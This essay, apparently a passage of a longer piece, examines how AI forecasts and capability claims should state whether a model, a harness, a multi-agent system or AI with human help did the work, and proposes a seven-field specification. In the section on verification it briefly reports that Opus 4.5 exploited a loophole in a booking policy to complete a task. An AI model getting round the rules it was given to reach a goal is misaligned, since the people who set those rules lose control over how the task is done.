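Establishing that no member could pass alone would be much harder. The image agent might send difficult work to an undisclosed large general model that could complete 95 of the tasks by itself. The network would then appear to have general intelligence that none of its parts had, even though a single system had already reached the threshold. A member could also fail alone because of a poor harness. And since companies can replace their agents at any time, next week's test might measure a different network under the same names.

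The observer might not know which participants are AI. *Autoreflection* (2026) gives an example from a website for papers by AI agents, where the apparent participants in a discussion could be a single agent called JiroWatanabe, its subagents, or people pretending to be agents. What looks like a community could therefore be one system, or its best ideas could come from people.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner and recording its actions in a tamper-proof log. This would show who was responsible for each agent and which messages it exchanged. It wouldn't prove that software wrote them, because a person could work behind a registered account.

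Running copies of all the agents in an isolated environment would be more convincing, since no person or outside model could help. But their owners would have to agree, and someone would have to choose which agents to include and keep them unchanged during the test. The result would show what that fixed collection could do, but the open ecosystem would have kept changing in the meantime.

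## How can a forecast or a claim state its unit?

Most AI forecasts and claims can state their unit in seven short entries, which often fit into two sentences for a published result. Without these entries, people can agree on a probability while having different events in mind.

### What happens when the unit is missing

The blog Astral Codex Ten held a forecasting contest with Metaculus for 2026. One question was whether an AI-created song would reach the top 20 of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, before 2027. A commenter on the blog wondered what would count as "AI-created". People might compose a song and have an AI sing it, or an AI might draft the words while people edited them, wrote the music and sang. A musician might generate thousands of instrument loops with AI and use a couple as backing. The commenter's estimate of the probability ranged from 5% to 80%,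 depending on the judging criteria.

Another reader replied that the criteria were on the question's own page, so the commenter could have avoided the problem. But anyone who forecasts from the headline alone has the same problem without noticing it. By August 2026, Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20* had 911 forecasters and a combined estimate of 26%. A forecaster could reach that number by reading the criteria and judging the event 26% likely, or by giving 5% to a strict reading and 80% to a loose one, and guessing the strict reading was 72% likely to apply.

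The general rule is

P(yes) = Σ P(reading) × P(event given that reading).

In this invented example, two forecasters consider the same four readings of the prediction that by the end of 2028, AI will solve research problems in mathematics as reliably as specialists. A reading's weight is the probability that it is the one that counts.

| Reading | A's weight | A's probability of success | B's weight | B's probability of success |
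|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| A general-purpose agent | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Any AI-only system | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| AI with mathematicians helping | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

A's forecast is 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.43, and B's is 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.065 + 0.085 = 0.43. The totals match because B is more optimistic about AI under every reading but also expects a stricter judge. If the question's author then announced that only a single model counts, A would drop to 15% and B to 30%. Two forecasters with the same views about AI can also give different totals. If B shared all of A's views about AI but kept B's own weights, B would say 31%, and the two would seem to disagree about the technology.

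The unit can also change the baseline for a forecast. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about the hard problems in a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best accuracy in 2026 to be 14%. A reader commented that when the question was asked, the four leading models had each solved one problem out of 15, or about 7%, but together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. So the forecast was twice the best score of any single model but lower than the four models' combined score. GPT-5.2 then solved five problems, which was five times the previous best score but, by the reader's count, only two more than the combined total.

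One sentence in a question can remove much of this uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* describes a 2016 survey that asked when AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40. The survey specified that "The system should output the complete song as an audio file." RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023) required AI only for the primary vocals. Either wording would have answered most of the commenter's questions.

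Even when the unit is fixed, a forecast can depend on how the question is asked. The 2016 survey got an answer of 27.5% when it asked for the chance of a Top 40 song within ten years, but an answer of ten years when it asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%.

### A specification in seven fields

The table applies the specification to a result from First Proof's second round, in which ProofCouncil passed six of ten research problems.

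| Field | Entry for ProofCouncil | Failure that the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, with other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Readers credit one model with work that needed several |
| Harness, its author, and whether it was made for the task | ProofCouncil, which a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus made for research mathematics | Readers mistake an engineer's knowledge of the task for the model's ability |
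| Same configuration for every task? | Yes | A developer adds up the best results of different set-ups |
| Instances and budget | A council of models, with 24 hours and $3,186 for the ten problems | A very large search looks like one efficient attempt |
| Human input before, during and after | Before: building the harness and tuning it on practice problems. During and after: none | "Autonomous" hides hints, repairs or editing |
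| Who selects the answer | The system | An expert's judgement counts as the AI's |
| Who verifies it | Specialist referees who didn't know which system wrote the proof, then editors | A system's own report of success counts as success |

As a claim, this could read: "ProofCouncil, a harness for research mathematics, used GPT-5.5 Pro and several other models to pass six of ten new problems within 24 hours for $3,186. It chose its own answers and had no human help during the run, and independent specialists refereed the proofs without knowing their source." That is longer than "AI solves six research problems", but it fits in the first paragraph of a press release.

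An entry on whether the harness was "made for the task" needs more detail than a yes or no. ProofCouncil's developers made it for a whole field, while ARC Prize's replay harness contained the solutions to particular games. A useful entry includes which of these the harness more closely resembles and whether its builders had seen the test tasks.

The configuration field matters because a total can be higher than any single system achieved. For example, two versions of Google's Aletheia together solved six First Proof problems, but neither solved all six. A forecast can require the same configuration throughout, and if it also needs to exclude a bundle of specialist systems, it can add a clause requiring a unified system.

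A forecast or claim should list human input separately for the stages before, during and after the AI's work, since "no human intervention" usually refers only to the middle stage. If people helped substantially, an interaction card can give the details. If they chose among finished answers, the entry should also say how many there were.

The verification field must state both what counts as success and who decides. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's message that it has booked a flight from the state of the booking system afterwards. In one test, Opus 4.5 solved a customer's problem by finding a loophole in the booking policy, which the test counted as a failure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting separately what a system attempted, what it technically completed, what complied with the rules and what an outsider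 verified. Opus 4.5's solution would then be reported as technically completed, and readers could see that the dispute was about compliance.

Several AI judges can share the same weakness. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three agents running Gemini 3 Pro to decide the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions, with Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. The three Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any questions, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. A human forecaster who checked 100 of the questions found three that needed annulment. A specification that calls for three AI judges should therefore state whether they run on the same model.

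The choice of verifier can also change the probability of the event. *No fully AI-generated song will reach #1 on the Billboard Hot 100*, a published prediction for 2026, counts a song only if the artist, the label or credible media reports confirm that AI made the vocals, lyrics and music. Such a hit might not count if its makers didn't disclose AI's role, so a forecaster has to predict whether that role will be confirmed as well as whether the song will reach #1.

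### One milestone as three questions

The prediction about research mathematics fails the "clairvoyance test", which Metaculus attributes to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who could see everything that happened by the end of 2028 still couldn't say definitively whether the prediction came true. For such cases, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest asking a series of specific questions instead.

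Three questions could share this wording: "Before January 1, 2029, will [unit] pass at least nine of ten new problems in a First Proof round?" They would also share these conditions:

- The organisers run each entry, accept one answer per problem and use referees who don't know its source.
- Each entry has 24 hours and may spend at most $5,000 on computing, in 2026 dollars.
- People may build and train the system beforehand without seeing the problems. Once it has the problems, nobody helps it or chooses among its answers.
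- If no round before the deadline includes an entry of each kind, Metaculus annuls all three questions.

Only the unit differs.

| Question | Unit | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single model | One fixed set of weights, running as one instance per problem, without tools, in a published minimal harness that carries forward only the model's own notes | 15% | 30% |
| 2. General-purpose agent | The unit in question 1, or one model in any public harness that nobody built or tuned for mathematics, with tools and extra instances if the harness offers them | 40% | 50% |
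| 3. Any AI-only system | Either unit above, or any combination of models and harnesses, including one made for mathematics | 60% | 65% |

Every success that counts for question 1 also counts for question 2, and every success that counts for question 2 also counts for question 3. The probabilities must therefore satisfy

P(single model) ≤ P(general-purpose agent) ≤ P(any AI-only system).

A forecaster who gives 40% to the second question and 35% to the third has made a mistake, however AI develops. The gaps between A's answers imply a 25% chance that a general-purpose agent passes in time but no single model does, and a 20% chance that only some other AI-only system passes. A and B are 15 points apart on whether a single model will pass in time, but only 5 points apart on whether any AI-only system will. Their shared 43% hid this disagreement.

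A fourth question could allow mathematicians to help, but it would have to limit their help, because mathematicians can already solve such problems without AI.

A question that accepts a wider unit is sure to deserve at least as high a probability as a narrower one only if its other terms are at least as generous. Two questions about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems of which one has an officially recognised solution, show how easily this order fails. Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) asks whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them, so a mathematician with an AI assistant could be enough. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a much narrower unit, an AI system working independently. Its 17 forecasters nevertheless gave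 the higher probability, 26.5% for success before 2030, while the median LEAP expert and superforecaster each gave about 20% for the end of 2030, a year later.

The groups are different and one is very small, so the gap may mean little. The two questions also differ in what counts as solved. Metaculus requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, while LEAP relies on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says he gave 2% for 2027 because of this waiting period, but 40% for 2030. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof when the company disclosed it in September 2026, the institute couldn't have recognised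 it before September 2028.

LEAP defines the AI's share of the work by requiring a majority of five specialists to agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". This applies the removal test to the AI instead of the people. The test can show that the AI was necessary, but not that it worked alone.

### What question writers do now

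Metaculus gives question writers good general advice, which is to define their terms, consider edge cases, name fallback sources and leave little room for discretion. But a writer could follow most of this and still write "an AI" without saying what it includes. An older form, Metaculus' *Question template*, has sections for context, resolution criteria, sources, fine print and a log of changes, but none for who or what must perform the feat.

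Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, a headline shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. "Will AI solve nine of ten research problems?" would therefore be a poor headline for question 1 above, because many people would forecast the wider event. "Will a single model without tools solve nine of ten research problems?" would be better. The checklist also discourages criteria that depend on someone saying particular words. Metaculus' general AI question fits this advice poorly, since a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers can settle it.

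*Best practices for question writing* describes two failures that a strict unit can cause. In a "spurious resolution", an event satisfies the question's wording but not its intent, as when a system that routes tasks to four narrow programs passes a test of general ability. In a "trivial pathway", the answer depends on something other than the difficulty of the task. For example, so few people were working on a superhuman Angry Birds agent without hardcoded knowledge that a forecast about one depended mainly on whether anyone would try. A question about a single model without tools has the same weakness if companies only ever enter elaborate systems. The three questions above therefore need a round with an entry of each kind.

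FRI's wording specifies some fields and leaves others open. In its 2025 scenarios, AI has a capability "if there exists an AI system that can do it" reliably and for no more than the salary of a suitable professional working for the same time. In its scenario for rapid progress, a "single AI agent" can write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film, negotiate the contracts and run the marketing, while "its sibling agents" manage the publishing company and the film studio. This scenario separates what one agent must do from what several may do together, but it doesn't specify whether the sibling agents must share a model.

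The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for its survey as a "commercially available AI system". The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and its running cost can't exceed five times the cost of equivalent human labour. "Commercially available" excludes a model that a company uses only internally, and the cost limit indirectly restricts the number of copies. The definition doesn't say whether each occupation may have its own harness, so it's unclear whether hundreds of specialised agents sold under one name would qualify. A footnote to the same article sets a harder test, exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

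FRI also dropped a question about AI tutoring from its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation". According to Mayland, a poorly defined question may produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

### What evaluators disclose

Standards for reporting tests come closer to covering the seven fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a description of the prompts, tools, harness and resource limits. If the testers used no tools or no special harness, they must say so. This rule is worth copying because, without it, readers can't tell whether a report that doesn't mention tools means that the testers used none or that they didn't think to mention them.

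*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes a longer minimum standard that covers subagents, retries, the exact model, repeated trials, costs and how often people intervened. When a group of agents competes with a single agent, both should have the same total budget. The six items have no separate entry for who chose the final answer, although the harness description would cover it if software made the choice.

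*Harness-Bench* (2026) shows how specific such a report can be. It compares ten models in seven harnesses on 300 tasks and gives the version of each harness, such as 2.1.220 for Claude Code and 0.145.0 for Codex. Each run was limited to 150 turns and a context of 200,000 tokens. It also reports that each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once, so readers know it didn't measure how much results vary between runs.

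Version numbers are necessary because commercial harnesses keep changing. *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoided product harnesses because nobody can reproduce a score once the product has updated. It ran every model in the same published code instead.

Government guidance is less developed. When NIST, the US standards agency, called for comments in 2026 on its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and companies may choose whether to follow them. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, produced a best-practice document that leaves harness design and other agent-specific problems to separate documents, including NIST's.

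A forecaster can't copy these standards unchanged, because an evaluator describes a harness that exists, while a forecast for 2030 has to cover harnesses that nobody has built. Claims should therefore give names and version numbers, and forecasts should use categories, such as "a public harness that nobody built or tuned for mathematics".

### When precise terms stop working

Even categories go out of date. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem over longer periods, because the world has more time to change in ways the question's author didn't expect. Suppose a question from early 2026 excluded "any memory software outside the model". If OpenAI later made its API's memory settings permanent, judges would have to either disqualify every new OpenAI model or ignore the condition. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after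 it opens, since people have already forecast on the old terms.

A forecasting question that names a particular test is precise, but it works only while that test is in use. ARC Prize now labels its scores by harness, so a question can specify the Standard harness, but it also needs a fallback in case ARC Prize stops using that harness. A condition about what the software was made for, like Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3, would probably last longer.

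People may not read long criteria. One participant in the Astral Codex Ten contest skipped eight questions, some highly technical, after a search of a few seconds found no prediction market to copy. The song question attracted 911 forecasters and the question about an AI "operating independently" only 17. The song question was in a contest with a $10,000 prize, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of length, but a forecast from 17 people is still less useful than one from several hundred.

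Strict units also take longer to check. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Bosse and colleagues found that resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes on average, and their questions were mostly about news events. Reading an agent's logs to check whether someone gave it a hint could take days. A forecasting question with a strict unit should therefore require the developer or an independent tester to publish a statement about human input, which the staff can look up.

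Some writers prefer judgement to longer rules. *Systematizing epistemics* recommends letting the intention behind a question guide its resolution when the wording is ambiguous. *Long list of AI questions* leaves many decisions to the subjective judgement of a "resolution council", and Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, introduced a council of AI researchers for this purpose. Both approaches handle surprises better than a fixed list, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule, as they do with the unified-system clause.

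A combination seems best, with the unit named in a few words in the headline, the seven fields in the fine print, and one sentence stating the purpose, such as "This question is about whether AI still needs a mathematician's judgement." Authors can leave out fields that hardly affect their own estimate. For example, they can omit a limit on instances if allowing ten instead of one would change the estimate by only a point or two, but they should put it in the headline if the estimate would go from 5% to 80%.

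Outsiders can't check some terms, however clearly the author writes them. A commercial API might run several instances, send some requests to another model or keep some reasoning hidden from testers, so the answer to a question about "one fixed set of weights" depends on the company's own description. The author could instead treat everything behind one model name in the API as the unit, which is easy to check but may include several models. The author could also accept only models with published weights, which testers can run themselves. This would give the most reliable answer but exclude GPT-6 Astra and many other leading models, so the milestone would probably arrive later. Companies making claims about their own systems don't have this problem, because they can find out what ran behind the API and publish it.
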